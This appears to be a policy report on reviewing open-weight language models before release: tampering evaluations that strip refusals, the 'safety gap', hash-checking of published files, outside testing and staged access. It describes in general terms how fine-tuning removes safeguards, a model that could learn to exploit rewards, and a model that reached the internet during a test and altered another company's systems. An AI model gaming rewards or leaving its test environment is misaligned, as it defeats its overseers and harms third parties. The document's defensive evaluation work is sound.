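A developer could argue that its model needs less tampering evaluation because the safeguards are hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced TAR, a method for training such safeguards, and found that it was the first to withstand the attacks in the paper's own evaluation.

Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and another method, RepNoise. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this work showed small changes in an attacker's training settings could remove safeguards meant to resist tampering. The original tests may have been accurate for the settings Tamirisa and colleagues used, but an attacker can choose others. A claim that a safeguard is durable is therefore much stronger if someone other than its inventors has searched for settings that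 defeat it.

Resistance measured in training examples can't be compared directly with resistance measured in training steps, because one step can process many examples. Casper and colleagues say that inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In independent tests, the best methods withstood several hundred steps. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples. Reviewers should ask for the number of examples, steps and tokens, and for the computing power used.

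Some safety claims hold only if attackers leave part of the model unchanged. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a design in which users can retrain most of a model but the developer protects a small part important for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The evaluation excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this would cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. In a normal open-weight release, however, users have all the weights and can change any of them. Before relying on this result, a reviewer would need to know what prevents users from changing the protected part and how much it would cost to bypass that protection.

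A common set of tests would make such claims easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) brings together many attacks and defences, including fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data and attacks in several languages. It also measures whether the model remains useful after tampering. Without that measurement, a reviewer might count an attack as successful even though it left the model unable to do anything well. The measurement is also useful for defences, because Casper and colleagues report that methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency.

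### The gap grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues built a free toolkit that tests a model before and after removing its safeguards. They call the difference in dangerous capability the safety gap. Ideally, they would have measured it by asking realistic dangerous questions and checking the answers against those of experts, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be hazardous. They therefore combined two simpler measurements, the share of harmful requests the model complies with (c) and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge (a). The estimated dangerous capability is

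E = c × a

If removing the safeguards raises compliance from c₀ to c₁ and leaves accuracy a unchanged, the gap is a(c₁ − c₀). Suppose compliance rises from 5% to 95%. A small model with 30% accuracy would have a gap of 0.27, and a large one with 80% accuracy would have a gap of 0.72, because the large model has more knowledge for the safeguards to block.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models got larger. A developer that publishes several sizes of a model therefore cannot rely on a tampering evaluation of the smallest one.

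The estimate is rough. The questions have four answer choices, so a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing and could appear to have some dangerous capability. Multiplying the two measurements also assumes that a model knows as much about the requests it refuses as about those it accepts. Both model families date from 2024, so the exact sizes of the gaps may not apply to current models, though there is no obvious reason for the pattern to have reversed.

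A small gap can also be misleading, because it may mean that the model knows little or that it had hardly any safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten browser-attack tasks, so removing its refusals could not have raised its compliance on them. Reviewers therefore need the scores before and after tampering as well as the difference between them.

### Cost, hazard and when to stop

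Small developers do not have OpenAI's budget, but they do not need to copy its whole study for every release. Removing refusals is much cheaper than training a model to excel at biology or hacking. The toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues can run such a test on models of up to about 300 billion parameters with a single eight-processor machine. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, would be too large for that setup, but a company that trains models of that size already has a lot of computing power.

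A developer could test every release candidate with its refusals removed, and pay for specialist training only if the results come close to a danger threshold or exceed those of existing open-weight models. This would cost less but could miss a model that needs only a little specialist training to become dangerous. A developer that has added a lot of new training in a sensitive field, as Z.AI did for GLM-5.3, should therefore run the test with specialist training whatever the first results are.

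Tampering evaluations also create a risk, because the modified copy may give dangerous help that the original would refuse. If the developer publishes the original, outsiders can make similar copies themselves, so the developer's copy adds little lasting risk. The risk is more serious if the developer keeps the model private because of the test results, since a thief could then steal a version that nobody else could have made.

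Developers can limit this hazard by keeping modified copies on isolated machines, giving few people access and deleting the copies afterward. OpenAI did not release its modified weights and described its methods only in general terms. Most of its biology tests used harmless questions about laboratory skills that an attacker would also need. Such questions make the tests safer to run but provide less direct evidence of the risk, because a model's success on ordinary laboratory problems does not prove that it could help someone make a weapon.

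It is hard to decide when to stop testing. Testers can stop if a modified model crosses a danger threshold, but if it stays below, another method or better data might still push it over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

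A developer can still set a sensible limit by writing down, before testing, the attacker's budget, the modifications to try and the score that would prevent publication. It would stop testing when the budget ran out, and would not publish if the best score was too close to the limit. For example, if the limit is 50% and the modified model scores 48% with a margin of error of five points, the true score could be above the limit. If extra effort no longer raises the score, that is useful supporting evidence, as it was in OpenAI's cyber tests, but the testers may have run out of good ideas.

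### How common these tests are

The gpt-oss study was the only case Casper and colleagues knew of, but other developers have since reported such tests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, a fully open multilingual model, made a version of each release candidate with refusals removed. They tested these versions and gave outside evaluators access. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company tested its Inkling models after training them to comply with harmful requests, but it gives no scores.

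The Apertus tests cover less than OpenAI's study because a version without refusals shows what the model already knows, but not what it could learn from further training in biology or hacking. The developers share a report on their manual review only on request, so readers of the technical report cannot judge all the evidence. Still, making a version without refusals for every candidate is useful because it reveals whether dangerous capability is rising from one candidate to the next.

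Published tampering evaluations still seem uncommon, judging by the RAND review and the GLM-5.3 model card. A developer that runs these tests privately could publish its assumptions about the attacker, the kinds of modification it tried, and the model's scores before and after, without explaining how to repeat the attack.

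## Checking that the published files are the tested ones

Safety test results may not hold if the developer publishes different files from the ones tested. This can happen innocently. Training may continue during the safety tests, so the testers examine one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and the developer publishes a later one. An engineer may correct the tokenizer or chat template just before publication, or add a quantised copy that nobody has tested. The developer may test the model with its own system prompt and publish it without one. It can also replace files on the download page after the release without changing the model's name.

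### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not publish

On 5 April 2025, Meta published the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the ranked version, which Meta had optimised "for conversationality", was not the one people could download.

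LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to rank the Hugging Face version and said it would update its policies (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on LMArena.

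The published Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The fall in rank exaggerates the difference, since many models had nearly the same score. But the two versions clearly behaved differently. The version ranked earlier wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site in the month before the release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard. They object on statistical as well as ethical grounds, because picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if every score was obtained honestly. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be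 about 20 points too high on average. The same happens if a developer runs a refusal test on many checkpoints and publishes the one that scores best, so the developer should test that checkpoint again with new prompts.

LMArena does not measure safety, but Meta's safety results have a similar gap. Meta reported in its announcement that Llama 4 refused to answer questions on contested political and social topics less than 2% of the time, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It did not specify whether the Llama 4 figure was for Scout, Maverick or the experimental version, so readers cannot match it to a set of files.

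Some users also complained that the published models worked better on some services than on others. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the difference to hosting companies still adjusting their software, because Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready".

### The same Kimi K2 weights on different hosts

Moonshot had a similar problem with Kimi K2, whose performance it described as "inconsistent across API vendors" (the companies that host the model) in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). It therefore published a test of tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run a program such as a web search. The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

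vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran this test on a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. From about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The published files produced only 218 valid calls under vLLM.

The engineer traced the failures to three faults in how the template and vLLM worked together:

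1. Moonshot's template had an optional setting that added a marker to open the model's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passes on only settings that a template openly declares, and Moonshot had not declared this one. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into another data format, and the template pasted the raw data into the prompt.
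3. vLLM rejected tool calls whose identifiers did not exactly follow Moonshot's format. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting identifiers in the conversation history before the model sees them.

Moonshot corrected the template and tokenizer settings on Hugging Face, and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Another 318 calls were invalid, some because the model tried to use tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this, but vLLM did not have one. Someone who tested only Moonshot's service would have credited the weights with reliability that came partly from the surrounding software.

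The engineer did not measure refusals, so the case does not show that a faulty template weakens safeguards. The concern is still reasonable, because developers normally use the official format when they train a model to refuse. A host that uses another format runs the model under conditions that the safety training may not have covered.

Moonshot later expanded its test. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot says that wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks the next token, caused many of the odd results users reported. It also found "widespread" differences between its own service and others, but gives no figures for individual hosts. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in making its competitors look unreliable. vLLM's account is stronger evidence because it includes the counts and explains each fault.

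The expanded test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. It covers settings, images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming, but not refusals or jailbreaks, so a host could pass it with weakened safeguards. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before users do. Adding a few hundred refusal prompts at that stage would take little extra work.

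### Version names and unannounced changes

Moonshot published the corrected template under the same model name as the faulty one, so two people who downloaded "Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905" at different times could have received files that behaved very differently. The correction helped users, but names on Hugging Face are generally a poor guide to what has changed.

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models. Only 3,471 of them (6.64%) had a version number in their name, and a sample of 384 names followed 148 patterns. About two thirds of the version numbers were whole, such as v2, and the rest had a decimal, such as v1.1. Whole-number versions had more changes on average, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. Developers seem to choose between the two fairly arbitrarily.

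Ajibode and colleagues also compared file hashes and counted 524,419 changes to weight files, about ten per model. These made up 40.87% of all file changes. The study's abstract describes that percentage as the share of weight changes that developers left out of names and documentation, but the detailed results do not support this.

The average of ten probably overstates how often finished models change. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) attributes most of the unusually high counts to software that uploads a new file after every training step. The models Ajibode and colleagues studied also derive from only 299 base models, so the figures mainly describe people who adapt other developers' work, and large developers may be more careful.

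Hugging Face lets developers mark a fixed version with a tag, but few seem to do so. In *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200,000 commits (recorded sets of changes) from over 50,000 models, but had only about 1,200 releases to study. Even if each release belonged to a different model, fewer than 3% of the models would have had one.

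The published weights can also differ in version from the code. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) covers 325 model families whose developers kept code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after an average of 15.82 days. In one Indonesian project, the developer changed the code and documentation on GitHub throughout July and August 2020 but did not update the Hugging Face page until 22 September. The researchers compared only the timing of changes, so they could not confirm that a later change on one site corresponded to an earlier one on the other. They recommend that developers record which version of the code produced each set of weights. This record would also help a reviewer find out how a release candidate was trained.

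### Freezing the release candidate

A developer can prevent most mismatches by freezing the release candidate before the final safety tests. To do this, it copies every file it plans to publish, including any quantised versions, to storage that the training team cannot alter.

It then computes a cryptographic hash of each file. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, unlike the hashes used to find abuse images, which also match slightly altered copies. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different one. The list of file names and hashes is called a manifest.

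Testers should record the manifest, system prompt, decoding settings and software version with every result. The model card should label any result that relied on a system prompt or filter that downloaders will not receive.

If someone finds a fault after the freeze, the developer fixes it and creates a new candidate with a new manifest. Comparing the two manifests shows which files changed. A corrected template may need only short tests of refusals and tool calls, but if the weights changed, the developer must decide again which earlier results still hold. The hashes cannot help with that decision because they don't measure how much the model's behaviour changed. Saving the same weights in a different file layout changes their hash without affecting behaviour, and a small mistake in a template can disable most tool calls while the hashes of the weights stay the same.

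### Testing quantised copies

Quantising rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. In a simple version, the software replaces a weight w with

s × round(w / s)

where s is the distance between neighbouring values. The error in each weight is at most s/2. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so s is much larger than in a 16-bit format. Billions of small errors combine as the model computes an answer, and a request that it only just refused before may now get through. Short benchmarks can miss such effects, which is why Moonshot checks hosts with long mathematical problems.

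The reviewer gives the original and quantised models the same prompts and compares their answers one by one. Both models might refuse 960 of 1,000 malicious requests, even though the quantised copy complies with 30 that the original refused and refuses 30 that the original answered. Those 30 new failures could include the most dangerous requests. Answers also vary by chance, so the reviewer should run the original twice to see how many differences arise without quantising.

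A developer cannot test every copy that other people will make, but it can publish its own tested copies in the most popular formats, which gives users less reason to download a stranger's. It can also publish the short test so that anyone who converts the model can run it on their copy.

### What a signature proves

A manifest on the download page offers little protection against an attacker who can replace files there, because the attacker can replace the manifest too. To solve this problem, the developer digitally signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the matching public key somewhere else. Users check the signature with the public key, compute the hashes of the files they downloaded and compare them with the manifest.

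If everything matches, someone who held the developer's private key signed these files, and nobody has changed them since. This does not show that the model is safe or that anyone tested it. Meta could have signed the published Maverick correctly, and the advertised LMArena score would still have belonged to another version. A thief who obtains the private key can also produce valid signatures for other files.

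Testers can connect their results to the files by signing a report that contains the hash of the manifest. Readers still have to trust that the testers did the work properly, but if someone attaches the report to a different version, the hashes won't match. Quantising a model changes its hashes, so the original signature does not cover the quantised copy. Whoever made the copy has to sign it and identify the original.

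The table shows why a developer needs both signed hashes and a repeated test.

| Mismatch | Do signed hashes reveal it? | Does a repeated test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uploads a later checkpoint than the tested one | Yes, if the test report includes the hashes | Only if the behaviour differs enough |
| An attacker replaces the weights after signing | Yes | Only if the behaviour differs enough |
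| The developer replaces a file and signs it again | Yes, for anyone who kept the old manifest | Only if the behaviour differs enough |
| The tested template fails in popular software | No | Yes, if the testers use that software |
| A host uses the wrong settings or its own quantised copy | No, because users cannot see the host's files | Often, if someone tests that host |

### Checking the download and recording later changes

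The repeated test should use a copy downloaded from the platform, ideally while the page is still private. A tester checks the signature and hashes on a clean machine, then follows the public instructions and runs the model with the software most users will choose.

The quickest comparison does not require running the model. The tester converts the same conversations into tokens with the software used in the safety tests and with the public software, and the two sequences should be identical. vLLM's article recommends inspecting the tokens to find the most subtle faults, and this comparison would also have exposed Kimi K2's missing marker.

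The tester then runs a short set of refusal, tool-call and capability prompts. For Kimi K2, valid tool calls fell from 32% of requests to about 5%, so 100 prompts would have been enough to notice the drop. Detecting smaller differences requires the larger samples used in regression tests. If the files match but the scores differ, the cause may be the scoring. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 36 to 43 after the company began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A".

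After publication, the developer should keep a public log of every file it replaces, with the date, the old and new hashes, the reason and the tests it repeated. A tag on each version lets researchers retrieve the old files and compare them. Users who need stable behaviour can request a particular commit instead of the latest files, but they have to follow the log to learn about corrections. vLLM's article helps Kimi K2 users choose a commit by identifying, for each model, the one after which the chat template works properly.

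## Outside testers, staged access and the decision to publish

After freezing the release candidate, the developer can give the same files to people outside the company. Outsiders may notice faults that the developer's staff missed, and they lose little if the release is delayed. But they can help only if they get suitable access early enough for a bad result to change the plan.

### What outside testers need

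The access testers need depends on what they are looking for. A hosted chat is enough to check how a model talks to a suicidal user, but testing whether an agent can break into a network requires tools, long running times and generous usage limits. Tse and colleagues conclude that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and the model's internal states, because attackers will be able to modify the weights directly.

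Unreleased weights could leak from a tester's machines, so some developers will prefer that testers use the company's machines or fine-tune the model through a hosted service. Testers also need the previous version and a list of what changed. They need permission to publish their findings too, because otherwise the public learns only what the developer passes on.

Outside tests can be fairly quick. The British and American government institutes needed a week for their preliminary report on Kimi K3, and CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. A realistic minimum for testing therefore seems to be one week for a point release and three weeks for a model with substantially new capabilities.

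American developers of open-weight models probably can't rely on their government's voluntary safety review, which apparently excludes those models. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University criticises the exclusion in Tech Policy Press. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same scrutiny. A review could include a tampering evaluation, which would address the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them.

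### Thinking Machines' review of Inkling

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. The company did not consider it one of the most capable models, so it mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

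Thinking Machines divided its internal tests into three parts:

1. Tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks measured what the model knew and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings.
2. A broader set covered direct requests for harmful content and harmful behaviour by agents with tools.
3. The last part paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that resembled them, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio.

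Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for answers that broke the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

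The company also trained copies of Inkling and its smaller relative, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and cyber tests. These copies remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) acknowledges that Inkling still sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play. It recommends that people who build products on the model add a filter such as Llama Guard instead of relying on the model's refusals.

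### What the Inkling review left out

The table gives some of the scores Thinking Machines published for two public tests of refusals. Higher scores are better in every column. The Inkling-Small figures come from Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
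| Inkling-Small | 98.4% | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.5% | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |

StrongREJECT no longer separates these models. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same score on it, but they differ by 42 points on the harmful requests in FORTRESS, where Inkling did well compared with other open-weight models. The company summarized its internal results as "in line with other open-weight models", but those models' scores vary so much that this could describe either a fairly cautious model or a very compliant one.

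Readers have only such summaries for the most serious risks. Neither the model card nor the longer account gives scores for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or names the models Thinking Machines compared Inkling with in those tests. The company does not say how long the outside testers worked or whether they had the weights. It describes training the copies to comply, but does not describe training them to excel at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did in its worst-case study.

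The data section is also thin. Inkling's developers used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final training phase, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), but in the model card they disclosed only that some data was synthetic. A reviewer who knew the source could have tested Inkling for Kimi's political biases. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data.

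Thinking Machines plans to publish the conditions that would stop a release, but it had not done so when it released Inkling, so outsiders can't tell what result would have changed its decision. Tse and colleagues date the longer account of the review to 31 July, 16 days after Inkling's weights became public.

The company was right to test Inkling-Small separately. It announced both models on 15 July but held back the smaller one's weights until 30 July, when testing was complete. Inkling-Small was better than Inkling at several agent tasks but 6.4 points worse at refusing the harmful requests in FORTRESS. The safety sections of the two model cards are nevertheless almost identical, so a reader has to compare the tables to notice the difference.

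### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

Reviewers for a scientific journal can demand more detail than a developer volunteers. Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on DeepSeek-R1 on 17 September 2025, almost eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

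DeepSeek submitted the manuscript on 14 February, and eight reviewers commented on it over several rounds, as the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025) reports. In response, DeepSeek added information about safety and the kinds of training data it had used. It disclosed details of its models' risks for the first time and acknowledged that open models are particularly easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek tested the safety of R1 and the earlier V3 on public benchmarks and its own tests, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

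*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* also describes how DeepSeek trained the model to be safe. The company collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. This reward model scored R1's visible reasoning as well as its final answer. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek introduced general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because R1 could learn to exploit such rewards if trained on them for too long. A reviewer who had known this before the release would have had good reason to test R1's refusals closely.

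DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the training data, so they could not fully check this. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the reviewers, said he could not be completely sure, though other laboratories' results suggested that DeepSeek would not have needed such examples. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* describes a later commentary that still criticized the limited safety evaluations and the lack of information about the data.

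Nature's review of the R1 paper improved the public record but came too late to affect the model's release. The review took about seven months, and DeepSeek replaced R1 with R1-0528 after only four. Journals are therefore better suited to checking training methods that a developer will use again than to deciding whether to publish a particular set of weights. Nature published the exchanges with the reviewers alongside the paper, and developers could likewise publish their outside testers' reports.

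### Widening access in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives more people access, or gives existing users more control, only after learning from the previous stage. The table lists the stages that Thinking Machines describes, followed by full publication.

| Access | What the developer can learn | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use for selected defenders | Which systems the model could attack, and what needs repair first | Watch use, change filters, withdraw the model |
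| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | How far training raises dangerous capabilities, and whether the model can help to build defences | Inspect the training, close accounts |
| Weights and internal states for vetted researchers | How the safeguards work inside the model and how they fail | Withdraw access, if the weights stay on its own machines |
| Monitored public use | What ordinary users ask for, and which faults they notice | Watch use, change filters, restore the old version |
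| Downloadable weights | How the model behaves after modification and in other software | Publish corrections that users may ignore |

Early access for defenders works like responsible disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before the public. For example, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare. Defenders need enough time to repair their systems, but Thinking Machines warns that the stages must move quickly, because lessons from an old model lose value as newer models appear.

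Monitored public use would give the developer of an open-weight model the kind of early warning that OpenAI got from GPT-4o's users. It is less useful for finding serious misuse, because filters are still on at this stage and the developer can identify accounts, so a patient attacker would wait for the weights.

Thinking Machines did not put Inkling through all these stages. It published the weights on the day it opened the model to the public for fine-tuning, so it learned nothing from monitored public use beforehand. The company believes that the stages need not follow a fixed order and that a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports. This may be reasonable for a model well behind the frontier, but it lets the company that wants to publish choose the stages.

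### Delays for safety and delays for other reasons

A developer may delay publishing an announced model's weights for reasons other than safety. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice, for different reasons. The first delay was to improve the product. The model was due in June 2025, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put it off because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*.

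In July, a week before the new release date, Altman announced that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He said that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). OpenAI's Aidan Clark made the same point (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). The model came out on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), so the safety delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI published its worst-case study the same day, which makes its explanation for the delay credible, though it is hard to tell which of the tests were done in those three weeks.

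Moonshot planned a gap of up to 11 days between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights. Whatever the reason, the gap allowed government testers to report on the model in time. The stated purpose of the 15-day delay for Inkling-Small and the two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was testing. To judge such a claim, a reviewer can ask which tests the developer ran during the delay and whether any result could have extended it.

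It also helps if the developer does not promise a release date. Altman said he did not know how long the tests would take, and Thinking Machines said it would release Inkling-Small's weights when testing was complete. Moonshot had publicly set a deadline for Kimi K3, so spending more time on the testers' findings would have meant missing it.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions.

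| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone modifies the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess |

The developer places a model by weighing its capabilities, setting, likely attackers and society's defences together, without a separate test for each.

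This flexibility makes the result hard to check. Two reviewers could agree about every test score and still choose different zones because one has more confidence in society's defences. The developer should therefore record the reasons for its judgement on each factor and which new facts would move the model to another zone.

A yellow-zone model also poses a problem for staged releases that end with downloadable weights. The risk is tolerable while the developer can screen users and monitor what they do, but publication removes those controls. Even after completing the earlier stages, the developer needs evidence that the model now meets the green standard, including after modification, before it publishes the weights. Without that evidence, the model should remain available only through the hosted service.

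### Testing the marginal-risk argument

Thinking Machines justified publishing Inkling mainly by its small marginal risk. Meta used a similar argument for Code World Model, which writes and reasons about code. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta concludes that the model poses no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem", and gives this as its reason for publishing the weights. The argument has four premises:

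1. Models with similar dangerous capabilities are already available.
2. The new model would not help an attacker more than they do, even after modification.
3. It is no easier to obtain, run or adapt.
4. A release that adds little risk is acceptable.

The first premise depends on what counts as available. If Meta's "AI ecosystem" includes closed models, the comparison may be too generous, because an attacker who uses a hosted model must get past filters and risks losing the account. Thinking Machines chose the stricter comparison with existing open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that developers need shared baselines for such comparisons, and that these are often difficult to establish.

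Only tampering evaluations that test the new and old models in the same way can support the second premise. If a developer reports only that the results were "comparable", without scores or margins of error, readers cannot check the premise.

The third premise is easy to overlook because two equally capable models can differ greatly in how much they cost to run. Inkling-Small scored 40 on an index of general capability and Inkling scored 41. Yet the quantised version of Inkling needs at least 600 GB of processor memory, while that of Inkling-Small needs 180 GB and can run on a single top-end processor. If Inkling had been the only comparable model, publishing Inkling-Small would have given many more people access to similar abilities. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is about the same size as Inkling-Small, also scored 40. This supports Thinking Machines' claim that publishing Inkling-Small did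 not meaningfully broaden access, at least for general ability.

The fourth premise is the most contentious, because each release raises the baseline for the next one and small increases can add up, as in the CyberGym example. A developer can reply that withholding its model alone would change little, because the others would still be available. That is a strong reply for a company that is catching up, but a company whose model exceeds every available open-weight model can't use it.

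A change in the baseline can also lower a release's estimated marginal risk without making anyone safer, as in OpenAI's study, where rivals' new models lowered the estimate for gpt-oss. The danger has decreased if the estimate fell because defenders repaired their systems, but if it fell because a rival published an equally dangerous model, the total danger has increased and the developer's release simply adds less to it. Reviewers should therefore ask why the estimate changed, and developers need some limits that don't depend on the baseline. The framework's red lines could serve this purpose if developers set them in advance and kept to them.

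A fair comparison would also measure the benefits against the baseline. If existing models are such close substitutes that a new one adds almost no risk, it may add little benefit too. The strongest case for publishing Inkling is that it offers something other models lack, such as good support for audio or easy customisation. But Thinking Machines was right to ask whether those advantages could help someone do harm.

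### Who can stop the release

Someone must have the authority to stop a release. Tse and colleagues cite proposals for developers to set up committees for open releases, carry out security assessments beforehand and prepare emergency plans. The committee's voting rule matters because one impatient member can push a release through if stopping it takes a unanimous vote. Requiring everyone's consent to publish instead lets one worried specialist hold the release back until the others have answered the objection.

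No one whose bonus depends on the launch date should help decide whether to publish the model. The people who decide also need to hear from testers directly, because the product team may soften an awkward finding when summarising it. A rule that every tester's concern must receive a written answer would have made OpenAI look into the early doubts about GPT-4o's behaviour.

The company also needs a technical control to enforce the decision, such as the upload lock that would have stopped the WizardLM-2 release. It can require two people to open the lock, one of them from the safety team, and record each time a senior manager overrules an objection. The record makes the manager think about having to explain the decision later, though it does not prevent a bad one.

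For now, the developer usually decides whether to publish a model. Outside testers can publish their findings, which may embarrass a developer into waiting. Governments have acknowledged that restricting the release of frontier open-weight models is one of the strongest safeguards, but according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, no clear mechanism exists for doing so. Officials would also need more confidence in the test results than current methods provide.

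### Correcting a flaw after publication

If a serious flaw is found after publication, the developer should first contact the companies that host the model, and do so privately if attackers could exploit the flaw, since a public notice would tell them where to look. Hosts can replace the files or add a filter for all their customers at once. This works best for very large models, because few people have the hardware to run them on their own. Inkling-Small needs much less hardware than Inkling, so hosts probably serve a smaller share of its users.

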